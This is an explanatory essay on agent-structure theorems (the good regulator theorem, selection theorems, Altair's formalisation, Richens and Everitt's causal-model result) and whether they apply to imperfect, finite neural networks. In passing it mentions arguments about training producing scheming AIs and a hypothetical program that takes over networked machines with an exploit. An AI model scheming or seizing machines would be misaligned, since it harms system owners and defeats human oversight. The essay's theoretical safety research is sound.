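# Do theorems about agent structure apply to finite, imperfect neural networks?

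## What agent-structure theorems claim, and the objection to them

An agent-structure theorem is a mathematical result showing that any system that achieves goals well enough, for instance by reaching many different goals in many different surroundings, must have a particular internal organisation, such as a model of the world it acts in. These theorems are studied in agent foundations, a branch of AI safety research that tries to work out mathematically what an agent is. People in the field care most about neural networks, which are programs whose behaviour depends on a very large number of values (weights) that training adjusts until the outputs score well. Researchers disagree about whether the theorems apply to these networks, because many of the theorems assume perfection and no trained network is perfect.

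### Policies, environments and regret

The usual setting cuts the world into two halves, an environment and a policy. The policy is the rule by which a system turns what it has observed, and the goal it has, into actions. Alex Altair (2024), in *Towards a formalization of the agent structure problem*, describes how the halves interact. At each time step the policy receives an observation o, updates its memory from m to m′, and puts out an action a. The environment takes in that action, moves from its state e to a new state e′, and puts out the next observation o′:

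m′ = f(m, o),  a = g(m′),  e′ = h(e, a),  o′ = k(e′)

The policy has access to o but not to e, just as a robot in a building can see the corridor in front of it but not the floor plan. Altair still measures performance on the sequence of environment states, because the point of acting is to change what happens in the environment. Running one policy in every environment in a class produces a collection of these sequences, which the performance measure maps to a single number.

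Regret is how far a policy falls short of the best possible one. Suppose the best policy gets a robot to the exit in time with probability 0.9 and another policy does so with probability 0.81. The absolute regret is 0.09, and the relative regret is 0.09 divided by 0.9, or 10 per cent. This relative regret is the failure rate δ, so the policy succeeds with (1 − δ) times the best achievable probability. A limit on regret can apply to every task or only to the average across tasks. A policy that matches the best one in 99 mazes and always fails in the hundredth has an average failure rate of 1 per cent but a worst-case failure rate of 100 per cent.

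### Behaviour and structure

Two robots are in a maze without loops. One keeps its left hand on the wall and walks. The other searches a map for the shortest route to the exit and follows it. The wall follower always gets out eventually, and Altair uses it as an example of a policy that does well with nothing agent-like about it. If the test is only whether the robot gets out, both robots have zero regret, so no theorem could show that a robot with a perfect score has a map.

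Harder tests distinguish the wall follower from the planner. At a junction where the left branch is a dead end ten steps long and the right branch reaches the exit in five, the wall follower walks ten steps in, ten back and five more, 25 in all, while the planner walks five. The wall follower would therefore miss a deadline of 20 steps. If the maze has loops, some blocks of wall are detached from the rest, and a wall follower that starts beside one may circle it forever without reaching the exit. Each added requirement rules out some policies that have no map. An agent-structure theorem is a proof that, past some point, the requirements rule out all such policies.

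The two robots differ in structure, meaning how each produces its actions, but this difference does not affect their scores on the easy test. *Behavior versus structure*, a page by Altair's research group Dovetail, illustrates the distinction with x + x and 2x, which give the same output for every input by different operations. Any function that a computer can calculate has infinitely many programs that calculate it. For agents, the structure in question usually has three parts, which are a world model, a planning process, and a representation of what the system values. The world model approximates the probabilities with which actions lead from one state of the environment to the next. The second robot's map is a simple world model. The planning process uses the world model to predict what candidate actions would bring about, and the system uses the representation of its values to choose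 among the predicted outcomes.

If many programs produce the same behaviour, an observer cannot tell from behaviour alone which one is running. A reader commenting on Tyler Tracy's *When Does External Behaviour Imply Internal Structure?* (2024) illustrated this with a box that has a button on top and a wire coming out. Pressing the button makes the wire live. The box may contain a simple switch, or the button may send a radio signal to a nearby receiver, where a second circuit does some computations and signals the box to close the circuit. Someone who sees only the button and the wire cannot tell which. Tracy agreed with most of this but replied that an observer usually knows more, such as how long the box takes to respond or how large the program is.

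A policy's size can help show that it is not a lookup table, which stores an action for each of finitely many inputs and gives one default action otherwise. Size here means description length, the number of bits needed to write the program down. Tracy considers a policy that must answer addition problems with numbers of up to ten digits. A lookup table could answer them all, but it would need about 10²⁰ rows, while a program that carries out addition fits on a page. So if the answers are right and the program is short, the program cannot be a table.

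Another of Tracy's examples comes close to a miniature agent-structure theorem. A policy faces a counter and two buttons, and the button that raises the counter changes from trial to trial. If a policy of reasonable size always brings the counter to the same value, it must remember which button does what, so it must have some internal state that tracks the environment. Once it has found the right button, though, it can act by reflex, pressing one button when the counter is below the target and the other when it is above. Success therefore requires the policy to remember one fact about the world, but not to plan.

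### The question and the research programme

Scott Garrabrant asked in August 2019 whether agent-like behaviour implies agent-like architecture. The *Agent-Structure Problem* index page on LessWrong, the forum where much of this discussion takes place, lists no earlier post. Garrabrant thought the question was badly specified and hoped that making it precise would teach people what its terms should mean. His version was also looser than most later ones. A giant lookup table would not refute it, because producing a table that behaves like an agent might take an agent, and the agent-like architecture could then be in the process that produced the table rather than in the table itself. This looseness weakens the claim considerably for neural networks. Training searches for weights that score well, so the claim could be true of a network that contains no planner.

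John Wentworth made the idea more definite in 2021, when he introduced the notion of a selection theorem on the same forum. A selection theorem is a proof that any system that passes some test of performance must have some property. The test may be natural selection or the training of a network. *Understanding Selection Theorems*, an introduction for newcomers, adds the examples of a researcher who keeps some designs and scraps others, and a market where traders thrive or go bankrupt.

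*Clarifying the Agent-Like Structure Problem* (2022) describes the theorem Wentworth most wanted from the programme, and was written after Thomas Kwa had offered $5,000 for a precise statement and proof. The theorem would show that if a system robustly steers distant parts of the world into a small set of their possible states, it very likely has an internal world model and a search process, with "probability approaching 1 with increasing model size" or optimisation power. Wentworth defines a search process as a component that takes in a problem or goal, from a fairly broad range, returns a plan, and exchanges nothing else of consequence with the rest of the system. Proving that a system merely acts as if it had these parts would not count. Wentworth also required a setting that could plausibly describe the everyday world, with facts hidden from the agent, and that could describe neural networks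 without an exponential blow-up in size. The problem therefore included concerns about realism from the start, although the conclusion was still about a limit.

Readers of the post soon raised possible counterexamples, including a computer programmed to wait 24 hours and then take over machines across the internet with a ready-made exploit. It changes distant parts of the world without planning. The reply was that it does so only until someone patches the flaw, whereas a planner would look for another, so the word "robustly" excludes the case. That reply is reasonable, but it makes the theorem depend more on the range of circumstances in which the system has to succeed.

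Alex Flint raised a different difficulty, which is that good performance alone does not guarantee that an agent keeps modelling and planning separate. Suppose one agent forms a world model and then plans with it. A second agent starts with some plan, samples many candidate world models, and scores each by how well it fits the data. For each model, it adjusts the plan slightly towards what would work better if that model were true, in proportion to the score. With enough repetition, the second agent should reach the same plan as the first, using more computation, but its memory never holds a best current model of the world. Flint thought it would be very interesting to prove that the most efficient version must keep modelling and planning separate.

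People worried about AI want such theorems because a system's structure affects what it will do in situations nobody has tested. A network that contains a planner and a goal will keep pursuing the goal in new situations, but one known only to have behaved like an agent on some inputs may do something quite different on others. Out of a similar concern, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) ask in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* how well an observer can infer an agent's beliefs from its behaviour, and how reliably those beliefs predict its actions in situations too numerous or too dangerous to test.

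Altair also thinks a theorem could improve arguments about whether training will produce scheming AIs. These arguments often rest on informal counts of how many possible networks are of each kind, and a theorem could make the counts rigorous. A proof would be most convenient if it used quantities that engineers already measure. Dovetail's *Agent structure problem* suggests measuring behaviour by training loss, the error score that training reduces, so that the loss would give a bound on how agentic a network is. A disproof would be welcome too, because it would mean that some systems perform reliably across many environments without being agents, and Dovetail expects those systems to be less dangerous.

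### The objection

The objection is that these theorems buy their conclusions with premises no trained network meets. It has three parts.

An agent-structure theorem may hold only for a policy with zero regret, or in the limit as regret goes to zero. But training stops at some loss above the minimum, and trained networks still make mistakes.

Another problem is breadth. The wall follower shows why a theorem needs varied environments or goals, because an agent can succeed with a trick when the tasks are few and alike. But some theorems assume success in every possible environment, or on every goal one could define, and a network trained on one video game falls far short of that. Large language models come closer because they train on text about nearly everything people write about, but that still doesn't cover every goal.

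The last part of the objection concerns size. To exclude lookup tables, some arguments are restricted to short programs, and Altair's proposed theorem is a limit statement in which program length is capped while performance and running time rise. Networks are long by comparison, since one with 7 billion weights at 16 bits each takes about 1.1 × 10¹¹ bits to write down. This part of the objection is easy to overstate, however, because a network can be much larger than ordinary programs and still be far too small to be a table of everything it can do. Tracy's addition table, at one bit per row, would need 10²⁰ bits, roughly 900 million times as many as the network. The network's size does leave room for a large collection of special-purpose rules, which is neither a table nor a planner.

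The objection could mean that the theorems are false of real networks or that they have no consequences for them, and the two versions call for different evidence. A network that doesn't meet a theorem's premises can't contradict it: if every policy with zero regret has a map, a policy with 5 per cent regret and no map is not a counterexample. The first version can therefore be right only about the inference people draw from the theorem, that a nearly perfect policy has a nearly complete map. Experiments on networks can test that inference. The second version is that real networks don't meet the premises, so the theorems imply nothing about them. Experiments can't answer this version, which requires theorems with weaker premises.

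Critics in the forum discussions lean towards one reading or the other, not always explicitly. One commenter, replying to a post by Tracy, mostly doubted the premises. Tracy had claimed that only a couple of structures remain possible once a utility-maximising agent has been through enough environments. The commenter replied that this assumes a great deal about which structures are feasible and how many environments are enough, and expected the claim to fail both for toy problems, which are "often optimized for a gotcha", and for real ones, with their "massive complexity and near-chaotic margins". The commenter preferred to say that a system "can be modeled as" having a structure, since many structures can generate very similar outputs.

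Others hold that language models already violate the assumptions of agent foundations. On their account, the field expected an advanced AI to have a short, intelligible decision process that could be separated from its knowledge of the world and would approach some ideal decision theory as the system grew stronger. They say that language models instead mix knowledge and decision-making in one set of weights, which has become harder to interpret with scale. If they are right, the inference from good performance to tidy structure fails in the most important case. This objection is weaker against a theorem that establishes only that a world model exists, in whatever form, than against Wentworth's hope for separate components.

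Defenders answer that reasoning about infinite cases is an ordinary tool. The standard proof that neural networks can approximate any function also allows them unlimited size, and it is still considered relevant to machine learning. In an argument over whether networks contain hierarchies of smaller agents, one participant said that current networks are probably too messy to show them. This drew a bolder reply, which has the merit of being testable. It was that if systems really converge on a structure as they become more capable, today's language models should already show something clearly distinct from noise, and the theory should fit better as the models improve.

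It also assumes that the guarantee weakens gradually as the failure rate δ rises from 0, which a limit theorem does not show. Suppose a theorem guarantees a complete map at δ = 0. The guaranteed fraction of the map might be 1 − δ, so that a policy with a 5 per cent failure rate must have at least 95 per cent of it. Or the guaranteed fraction might drop to zero as soon as δ is above 0. Both possibilities are consistent with the theorem, but its proof would give a reason to look for maps in imperfect networks only if something like the first were true.

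### Stable results and empty bounds

A result is stable if its conclusion still nearly holds when its assumptions only nearly hold. The guarantee of 1 − δ is stable, unlike the one that drops immediately to zero. Stability rebuts the objection that a theorem has no consequences for imperfect systems, but it leaves open how imperfect a system can be before the guarantee becomes useless.

That depends on the size of the error bound. Suppose someone wants to use a policy's behaviour to estimate the probability that a certain door in the maze is open. Probabilities run from 0 to 1, so a guess of 0.5, made without looking at the policy, is wrong by at most 0.5. An error bound of 0.5 is therefore empty, because it guarantees no more accuracy than that guess. Altair notes that a guaranteed minimum of agent structure has the same problem if the minimum is always zero, since the guarantee is then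 trivially true.

A stable result can still have an error bound too loose to be informative at the failure rates of real systems. Suppose, for illustration, that the error in the recovered probability is at most √δ, where δ is the policy's failure rate. This result is stable because the bound shrinks to zero as the policy approaches perfection. At δ = 0.01, the bound allows an error of 0.1, which is useful. At δ = 0.25 or higher, it allows an error of at least 0.5, so a blind guess of 0.5 does as well. Actual theorems with error bounds, which began to appear in 2024, have different formulas, and each is informative about a given network only if the network's failure rate is below the point where a blind guess does as well.

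## Results that hold only at the optimum or in a limit

Mathematicians proved that successful systems must contain models long before anyone attached error bounds to such claims. The best-known proof, from 1970, covers only perfect success. Later results on optimal policies, short programs and growing environments assume other ideals, and they differ in how much still holds when a finite number replaces the ideal.

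### The good regulator theorem

A regulator acts on a system to keep some outcome steady, as a control tower does with the traffic around an airport. In *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model* (1970), Conant and Ashby set out to prove that a regulator must model the system it regulates. They concluded that a living brain must form models of its surroundings insofar as it regulates successfully and efficiently.

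In their setting the system is in some state s, with fixed probabilities for each state. The regulator responds to s with an action r, and s and r together determine an outcome z. Success means that the outcome varies as little as possible, which they measure by its entropy:

H(Z) = −Σ p(z) log₂ p(z)

The entropy of the outcome, H(Z), is 0 bits if the outcome is always the same and 1 bit if there are two equally likely outcomes. An optimal regulator makes H(Z) as low as possible. The proof also assumes that all optimal regulators produce the same outcome probabilities.

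Suppose that when the system is in state s, an optimal regulator sometimes takes an action that leads to outcome z₁ and sometimes one that leads to z₂. It could then shift some probability towards whichever outcome is already more common overall. This would make the outcomes less evenly spread and lower their entropy, which is impossible if the entropy is already minimal. So all the actions an optimal regulator takes in state s lead to the same outcome, and it can use just one of them and remain optimal. The simplest optimal regulator therefore takes an action that is a function of the system's state, and this function is all that Conant and Ashby mean by a model.

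A function can have the same value for every input, so a regulator that ignores the system can still count as a model of it. Suppose a heater has a setting that brings a room to 30 degrees whatever the weather. A regulator that leaves the heater on that setting produces an outcome entropy of 0 and uses no randomness. It counts as a model of the weather, although it would work just as well with no sensors. The outcome need not be good either. *A Straightforward Explanation of the Good Regulator Theorem* (Harwood, 2024) repeats the example of a thermostat that drives a room to 350°F almost every time, and so has a very low outcome entropy.

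In other problems, a constant action is not optimal. If the system shows 0 or 1 with equal probability and the outcome is whether the regulator presses the matching button, always pressing the same button leaves 1 bit of entropy in the outcome, while always pressing the matching button leaves none. The optimal action must therefore depend on the system's state s. But the regulator in the theorem receives s as its input, so a wire from the input to the button would be enough to produce the optimal action.

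The theorem applies only when the outcome entropy is exactly minimal. It doesn't cover a regulator that presses the wrong button 1 per cent of the time, which has an outcome entropy of 0.08 bits. When the lowest possible entropy is 0, the theorem is easy to extend to imperfect regulators, because a regulator with outcome entropy H must produce one particular outcome with probability at least 2^(−H). At 0.08 bits, that is at least about 95 per cent of the time, and on those occasions the regulator's action must suit the system's state just as a perfect regulator's would. The extended version is no more informative about what is inside the regulator, and the theorem's definition of a model is a greater weakness than its requirement of perfection.

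For this reason, Wentworth gives the theorem no credit in *Clarifying the Agent-Like Structure Problem*. He had already proposed a repair, in February 2021 according to *Good Regulator Theorems*, an index page on LessWrong. In his version, the regulator receives information in two parts, and must decide what to keep from the first before it receives the second, which determines the task. Suppose the possible tasks are so varied that any two different beliefs about the system would call for different actions in at least one task. An optimal regulator's memory must then contain enough to work out the probability of each system state, given the first part. If the regulator also stores as little as possible, its memory contains exactly those probabilities.

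That is a claim about something inside the regulator, and it assumes that the regulator stores no more than it needs and makes perfect decisions. If a network stores more than it needs, only the "nothing else" part of the claim fails. The whole guarantee fails for a network that makes imperfect decisions, because it may act identically on two different beliefs and so have no need to keep them apart.

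Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A “good regulator theorem” for embodied agents*, doubt that the 1970 theorem extends far beyond its original setting, because artificial life researchers have built many systems that perform tasks with no apparent model. They prove instead that an observer can interpret any agent that succeeds at a regulation task as if it had a model. This result covers more systems, but the model is part of the observer's interpretation, so finding one doesn't show how the agent computes its actions.

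### How much an optimal policy reveals

*Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment* (Harwood, Faustino and Altair, 2026) calculates exactly how much someone would learn about an environment by finding out which policy is optimal in it, for one class of environments. The environment has a finite set of states S, and the agent has a finite set of actions A. Each state and action has a list of probabilities of moving to each state next. The agent sees the current state in full, has no memory and never acts at random, so its policy assigns one action to each state, and there are |A|^|S| possible policies. The reward depends only on the state and isn't the same in every state. The observer starts with no knowledge of the transition probabilities, represented by a uniform prior over all possible lists of them.

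Under these assumptions, the mutual information between the environment X and the optimal policy Π, which is the average amount that learning one reveals about the other, is

I(X; Π) = |S| log₂ |A| bits.

In the first of the proof's two main steps, Harwood and colleagues show that every policy is optimal in an equal share of the possible environments. For any two policies, they swap the effects of the two chosen actions in each state where the policies differ. The second policy then does in the altered environment what the first did in the original. The swap therefore turns every environment where the first policy is optimal into one where the second is, and it does not change the volume of a set of environments.

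The other step shows that ties between policies are negligible. The difference in value between two policies is a very smooth (real analytic) function of the transition probabilities. Unless such a function is zero everywhere, it is zero only on a set with no volume. This one is not zero everywhere, because one can construct an environment in which the two policies score differently. The policies therefore divide the space of environments into |A|^|S| parts of equal volume, and learning which part contains the true environment gives log₂ |A|^|S| bits of information. The result holds for total reward over a fixed number of steps (more than one, unless the agent might start in any state), long-run average reward, and reward discounted by a factor β at each step.

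A robot with two rooms and two buttons illustrates what an optimal policy reveals about its environment. One room has a charger, and the robot gets its reward for being there. Each button has some chance of leading to the charger from each room, so four probabilities describe the environment. In either room, the best button is the one more likely to lead to the charger. The optimal policy therefore reveals two comparisons, worth 2 bits, but not whether the better button works 90 per cent of the time or 30. For someone who starts with a uniform prior, learning the policy reduces the typical (root-mean-square) error in guessing one of the four probabilities only from 0.29 to 0.24. With ten states and four actions, the policy carries 20 bits, while the environment has 360 independent probabilities, which would take 2,880 bits to write down at eight bits each.

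The policy could not carry more than 20 bits, because it is a list of ten choices among four actions, and each choice takes two bits. Harwood and colleagues show that a policy can carry at most |S| log₂ |A| bits, whatever the observer's prior. In their setting an optimal policy reaches this maximum, so none of its choices are arbitrary.

The exact figure holds for the uniform prior and for any other prior that stays the same when the effects of two actions are swapped in any state. An observer who knows that the "left" button moves the robot left in every room doesn't have such a prior, and for that observer the optimal policy can carry less information. Environments with ties between optimal actions have no volume in the space of all environments, but people build many of them. For example, a robot crossing an open floor can often go north and then east, or east and then north, and arrive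 at the same time.

Harwood and colleagues leave open whether a near-optimal policy must carry a minimum amount of information. The simplest case suggests that the minimum would fall gradually as the allowed regret grows. Suppose a policy chooses once between two actions, whose chances of success are drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1, and its absolute regret is at most ε. The chances differ by more than ε with probability (1 − ε)², and the policy must then choose the better action. Otherwise it can choose at random, which carries no information. The least information the policy can carry is therefore (1 − ε)² bits, which is 1 bit at ε = 0, 0.81 bits at ε = 0.1 and 0.25 bits at ε = 0.5. Nobody has extended this to decisions that affect later ones, where small errors can accumulate.

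A theorem by Touchette and Lloyd covers imperfect controllers. They proved that if a controller reduces the entropy of its surroundings by more than any controller without sensors could, it needs at least one bit of information about the initial state for each extra bit of reduction. But as Harwood and colleagues point out, the theorem covers only a single time step and goals that amount to reducing entropy. Neither result specifies the form in which an agent holds the information, and a bare list of actions would satisfy both.

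### Altair's limit and the size of a lookup table

A theorem that infers structure from information has to exclude lookup tables. Altair's proposal in *Towards a formalization of the agent structure problem* does so by capping description length. He imagines a score for agent structure that is 0 for a lookup table and 1 for an ideal agent. He hopes to find a function f such that a policy scores at least f(T, Δ, L) if its program is at most L bits long and its performance after T time steps is within Δ of the ideal. One could then calculate a network's minimum score from its size, running time and performance. He also hopes that f approaches 1 as T grows, Δ shrinks to 0 and L decreases.

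If L is less than the length of the shortest ideal agent, there may be no program left that performs well. A policy can produce only finitely many sequences of actions in T steps, so there is a best achievable performance, and a threshold that kept rising would eventually exclude every policy. Altair therefore uses the gap Δ rather than performance itself. He presents all this as the outline of a theorem, not yet a conjecture, because the performance measure and the structure score are not yet defined.

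The part about lookup tables needs no limit, only arithmetic. Suppose an agent receives one of four observations at each step and chooses among four actions. A full table needs a row for every possible sequence of observations, and the number of rows for the first T steps is

4 + 4² + … + 4^T = (4^(T+1) − 4) / 3.

Each row takes 2 bits, because it stores only an action, and the rows can be kept in a fixed order that makes it unnecessary to store the observations. A network with 10⁹ parameters of 16 bits each has 1.6 × 10¹⁰ bits. A table for 16 steps has 5.7 billion rows and takes up 1.1 × 10¹⁰ bits, so it fits, but a table for 17 steps would need 4.6 × 10¹⁰ bits, which is too many. A network a thousand times larger could hold a table for only five more steps. If such a network acts well over hundreds of steps, whatever the observations, it cannot be using a full table.

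This reasoning is less secure for imperfect networks, because a policy that is allowed to fail sometimes can leave out rare histories. Suppose the observations are fairly predictable, with an entropy of half a bit per step instead of the maximum of 2 bits. Then roughly 2^(T/2) histories, rather than 4^T, make up nearly all the probability, and the same network could hold a table of them for 50 or 60 steps. This limit is still small, but it depends on how predictable the environment is as well as on the size of the network.

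Someone who can only query a program, but knows its length, can use a related count. *Ruling Out Lookup Tables* (Harwood, 2025) calculates the size of the smallest table that could reproduce a given set of answers, allowing for the best possible compression of the entries. For D tested inputs, if all the inputs and outputs are different, the table takes up at least 2D log₂(2D) bits. About 275 million correct answers are therefore enough to rule out a table for a program of 1.6 × 10¹⁰ bits. Ruling out a table does not establish what the program is instead, or even that it computes the function it appears to compute, since a different function could give the same answers on every input tested.

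Many programs are part table and part calculation. One program in the discussion below *Ruling Out Lookup Tables* finds the remainder of a number after division by 10, then looks up the square of that remainder in a short table. It gives the right answer for every number, so no amount of testing would rule it out. A network could similarly consist of millions of rules that each recognise a pattern and trigger a response. At 1,000 bits per rule, 1.6 × 10¹⁰ bits can hold 16 million rules, and because each rule applies to every history that contains its pattern, they can cover histories longer than 16 steps. The claim that a language model is a giant lookup table is more plausible if it means a collection of such rules than if it means a complete table.

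Capping program length does little to exclude rules of thumb, since a good one can be much shorter than a planner. A program that follows the left-hand wall takes only a few lines. Altair's cap must be high enough to allow an ideal agent, so it also allows every rule of thumb shorter than that agent. The other two quantities have to exclude those rules, and Altair expects agents to come to outperform them as the running time grows.

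The wall follower shows that this expectation can fail. In the maze where the planner reaches the exit in five steps, the wall follower takes 25. Both robots stay at the exit once they arrive. If performance is the share of time spent there, then after T steps the planner has scored (T − 5)/T and the wall follower (T − 25)/T. The gap is 20/T, which is 0.2 after 100 steps and 0.002 after 10,000. The wall follower's performance therefore approaches the ideal as T grows, though it never acquires any agent structure.

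The same example illustrates Altair's warning that a limit in several variables may depend on the path taken towards it. If the allowed gap Δ shrinks as 30/T, the wall follower passes at every T, so the guaranteed minimum of agent structure stays at 0. If Δ shrinks as 10/T, the wall follower fails at every T, and the minimum may rise. Both paths end at perfect performance over unlimited time. An engineer therefore couldn't use a statement about the end point alone to predict what a network with a known gap would be like after a known number of steps. That would require the function f, which nobody has.

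### Policies that keep succeeding as the environment grows

Altair mentions that tables can also be excluded by enlarging the range of environments until any finite table runs out of rows. *Robust Finite Policies are Nontrivially Structured* (Winter Cross, 2026) turns this idea into a theorem. The paper considers a sequence of finite environments, each of which contains the previous one and adds a new layer of states around it. Each environment has a finite set of goals, which also grows along the sequence. An initial condition is a starting state paired with a goal, and a policy's performance in an environment is the sum of its success probabilities over all initial conditions there. One policy is more robust than another if its performance grows faster as the environments get larger.

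A lookup table can mention only finitely many initial conditions. Suppose it mentions C of them. At best it succeeds on all of those, and for every other initial condition it takes its default action at every step. So

performance of table ≤ C + performance of always taking the default action.

As the environment grows, C stays fixed, and in the long run the table can do no better than a policy that takes one action forever. A policy more robust than every such constant policy is therefore not a lookup table.

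The limit concerns the size of the environment, and Cross notes that for every finite environment, a finite table can come arbitrarily close to the best possible performance. But the inequality also holds at finite sizes, where it gives a minimum for C. Suppose an environment has 10¹¹ initial conditions, and a policy succeeds on 90 per cent of them while no constant policy succeeds on more than 10 per cent. A table that matched the policy would have to list at least 8 × 10¹⁰ initial conditions. Even at one bit each, that is five times what fits into the network with 10⁹ parameters. Success across a wide but finite range of tasks is therefore enough to rule out a table if the size of the network is also known.

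The inequality is also more useful than the ranking by robustness. The ranking compares growth rates and ignores constant factors, so a policy that succeeds on 90 per cent of initial conditions at every environment size ranks equal to one that succeeds on 1 per cent. If some constant policy succeeds on 1 per cent at every size, no policy can be more robust than it, and the theorem as stated applies to no policy. The theorem can apply only where the success rate of every constant policy falls towards zero as the environment grows.

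To say something about structure, Cross assumes that a finite automaton implements the policy. A finite automaton has a fixed number of internal states, each labelled here with an action. It reads the history and the goal one symbol at a time, moving from state to state, and takes the action labelling the state where it stops. If only one action were the response to infinitely many inputs, the policy would be a finite lookup table with that action as its default. So if the policy is not a lookup table, at least two actions must each be the response to infinitely many inputs. For each of these actions, some of the inputs must be longer than the number of internal states, so the automaton visits some state twice while reading them. Its path therefore contains a loop, which it could repeat any number of times before stopping at the same action. This gives a "classifying" cycle for each of the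 two actions.

The two cycles can share the same ring of states. One machine that meets the description alternates between two states with different labels, so it responds to whether its input has an odd or even length. Another is a two-state machine that takes one action if the last symbol was 0 and another if it was 1. Neither has a world model or plans anything. Cross calls the cycles "a long way" from what would make a policy an agent, and suggests they show only that the policy exploits some pattern in its inputs. The same proof works for one fixed environment with a growing list of goals, and a similar result holds for pushdown automata, which have an unlimited stack of memory.

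Most networks with a fixed amount of memory satisfy the assumption about automata, since finitely many bits can take only finitely many values. But a network with just 1,000 bits of memory has about 10³⁰¹ possible states, and the argument guarantees a repeated state only on inputs longer than that, which no network will ever receive. So for real networks, the exclusion of tables still holds at finite sizes, but the structural conclusion does not.

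### Agents without separate parts

A theorem that ruled out every table and every collection of rules would still not show that modelling and planning are separate components. Flint illustrated this in the comments on *Clarifying the Agent-Like Structure Problem* with an agent that repeatedly adjusts a plan against many candidate world models without settling on one.

Suppose an agent has to decide where to wait for a parcel in a corridor ten metres long. It has two candidate models of the world. In one the parcel arrives at 0 metres, and in the other at 10. The evidence gives them weights of 0.7 and 0.3, and the penalty is the square of the agent's distance from the parcel. An agent with separate parts calculates the weights, stores them, and then works out that the best place to wait is at 3 metres. Flint's agent starts with an arbitrary plan, say 5 metres. In each round it scores both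 models, moves the plan towards each model's best position in proportion to that model's score, and discards the scores. If each round halves the remaining distance, the plan moves to 4 metres, then 3.5, then 3.25, and after ten rounds it is about 2 millimetres from the best place.

Flint later restated the argument more generally. If modelling and planning both work by gradual improvement of this kind, every agent that separates them has an unseparated equivalent that reaches the same plan in the limit of time. So no theorem could show that the best agents must have separate parts. This argument also depends on a limit, but this doesn't weaken it, because the two agents already behave almost identically after ten rounds.

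Altair's three quantities don't rule out the unseparated agent either. Its program need not be much longer than the separated agent's, its performance gap can be arbitrarily small, and T counts steps in the environment rather than the computation between them. The two agents differ in how much computation they use. With two models, ten rounds take the unseparated agent 20 scorings and the separated agent two.

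Wentworth did not respond directly to the construction, but he did answer a separate question from Flint about whether a single system that steers distant parts of the world without a world model or planning would disprove the conjecture. He said it could in principle, but he would not be surprised if the example instead revealed a condition missing from the problem statement. For instance, some counterexamples might work only in very specific circumstances, and one could then argue that they are unlikely to arise by chance in a large system. He thinks a disproof has to show that nothing basically like the claim is true.

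This reply is convincing against fragile counterexamples such as a computer with one ready-made exploit. It is less convincing against the unseparated agent, which copes with new circumstances as well as its separated counterpart does. Wentworth conjectures only that separate parts are very likely, so he could still argue that training rarely produces agents of Flint's kind. To support that, he would need evidence about training or a theorem that accounts for how much computation an agent uses.

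Flint gave an example that favours the second route. In it, a computer sends out robots every day, keeps the designs that gathered the most of some resource, and builds more like them. It improves its robots without any identifiable world model. To speed this up, engineers could use video of the robots to train a predictor of how well any design would do, and search for designs with high predicted performance. The system would then have a separate world model and planner, added purely for speed. Flint still suspected that this is only one of several ways to organise information for action.

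A theorem of this kind would be easier to state if agent structure could be measured by degree. One proposal from the forum discussions is to measure it by program length. The proposal starts with a program A that maximises utility and counts as a perfect agent. Any other policy's distance from A is the length in bits of the shortest instructions for turning A into that policy. The argument for this measure is that very few programs of a given length behave anything like A. If a policy behaves like A and its program is only slightly longer than A, it is probably A with a few changes, and therefore close to an agent in structure.

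The argument weakens as the program gets longer. If A takes a million bits, a network of 1.6 × 10¹⁰ bits is 16,000 times as long and has room for A with changes, for millions of rules, or for both. The instructions can always discard A and write out the network in full, so the distance from A is never much more than the network's own length, but that limit holds for every network of that size, whatever its structure. No algorithm can calculate the exact distance in general, because finding the shortest program for a task is uncomputable. Even for short programs, the counting argument works only if no unrelated program shorter than A behaves equally well. On an easy task there may well be one, such as the wall follower in a maze without a deadline.

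## Error bounds for agents with a guaranteed success rate

Since 2024, researchers have proved theorems showing that if an agent has bounded regret, an observer can recover a world model from the agent's choices alone, with bounded error. The observer gives the agent a series of carefully designed tasks and uses the agent's answers to infer how the environment works.

### Low regret under many interventions

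In *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) proved a result of this kind for causal models. A causal model describes which variables influence which others, and with what probabilities, so it predicts what happens when an intervention changes a variable. In their setting, an agent makes a single decision and receives a utility between 0 and 1 that depends on the decision and the state of the environment. Before the agent decides, an intervention may fix a variable at some value or alter it by a rule that ignores the other variables. The agent knows which intervention has taken place. Its regret here is an absolute difference in expected utility.

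If this regret is at most ε under every such intervention and every random mixture of them, the agent's policy determines an approximate causal model of the variables that affect the utility. The error in each of the model's probabilities grows in proportion to ε when ε is small. The theorem holds for almost all environments, and the exceptions are those where effects cancel exactly.

The proof works by finding the point at which the agent switches from one decision to another. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, illustrates this with a choice between two treatments, and the following example is similar. Drug A cures patients who carry a certain bacterium, drug B cures everyone else, and a cure has a utility of 1. An unknown fraction P of a hospital's patients carry the bacterium. An observer forms a group in which a share q are patients from this hospital and the rest are known to be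 free of the bacterium, then asks a doctor to choose one drug for the whole group. Drug A cures a fraction qP of the group and drug B cures 1 − qP. As q rises, the best choice changes from B to A at q = 1/(2P). If the doctor switches at q = 0.625, the observer can infer that P is 0.8.

A doctor with regret of up to ε may choose the worse drug whenever the two cure rates differ by no more than ε. The switch can then happen anywhere between (1 − ε)/(2P) and (1 + ε)/(2P). When P is 0.8, the observer's estimate is wrong by at most 0.008 if ε is 0.01, by 0.042 if ε is 0.05 and by 0.089 if ε is 0.1, so the maximum error grows almost linearly over this range. This near-linear growth does not continue to ε = 0.6, where the doctor may prescribe drug B every time and never switch, because drug A's cure rate is only 0.6 higher than drug B's even when every patient has the bacterium.

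Richens and Everitt call regret "small" when it is far below the best achievable expected utility, and therefore far below 1. Their proof suggests a stricter standard, that regret should be small compared with the difference in utility between the two decisions. The relative error in the switching point is ε divided by that difference, measured in the comparison case, which here is the group of patients without the bacterium. The difference is 1 in the example, but if choosing the right drug were worth only 0.1, a regret of 0.05 could move the switching point by half.

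When regret is large, the theorem guarantees nothing about the causal model as a whole. Richens and Everitt point out that a random policy can satisfy a loose enough limit, and such a policy requires no knowledge of the environment. Even when regret is small, the theorem gives no numerical bound on the error. The proof works backwards from the utility, using estimates for nearby variables to calculate those for more distant ones, and shows only how the accumulated error grows with ε. This procedure can also miss causal links whose effects are about as small as ε, although it never adds a link that does not exist. The result tolerates some regret, but how much depends on the environment.

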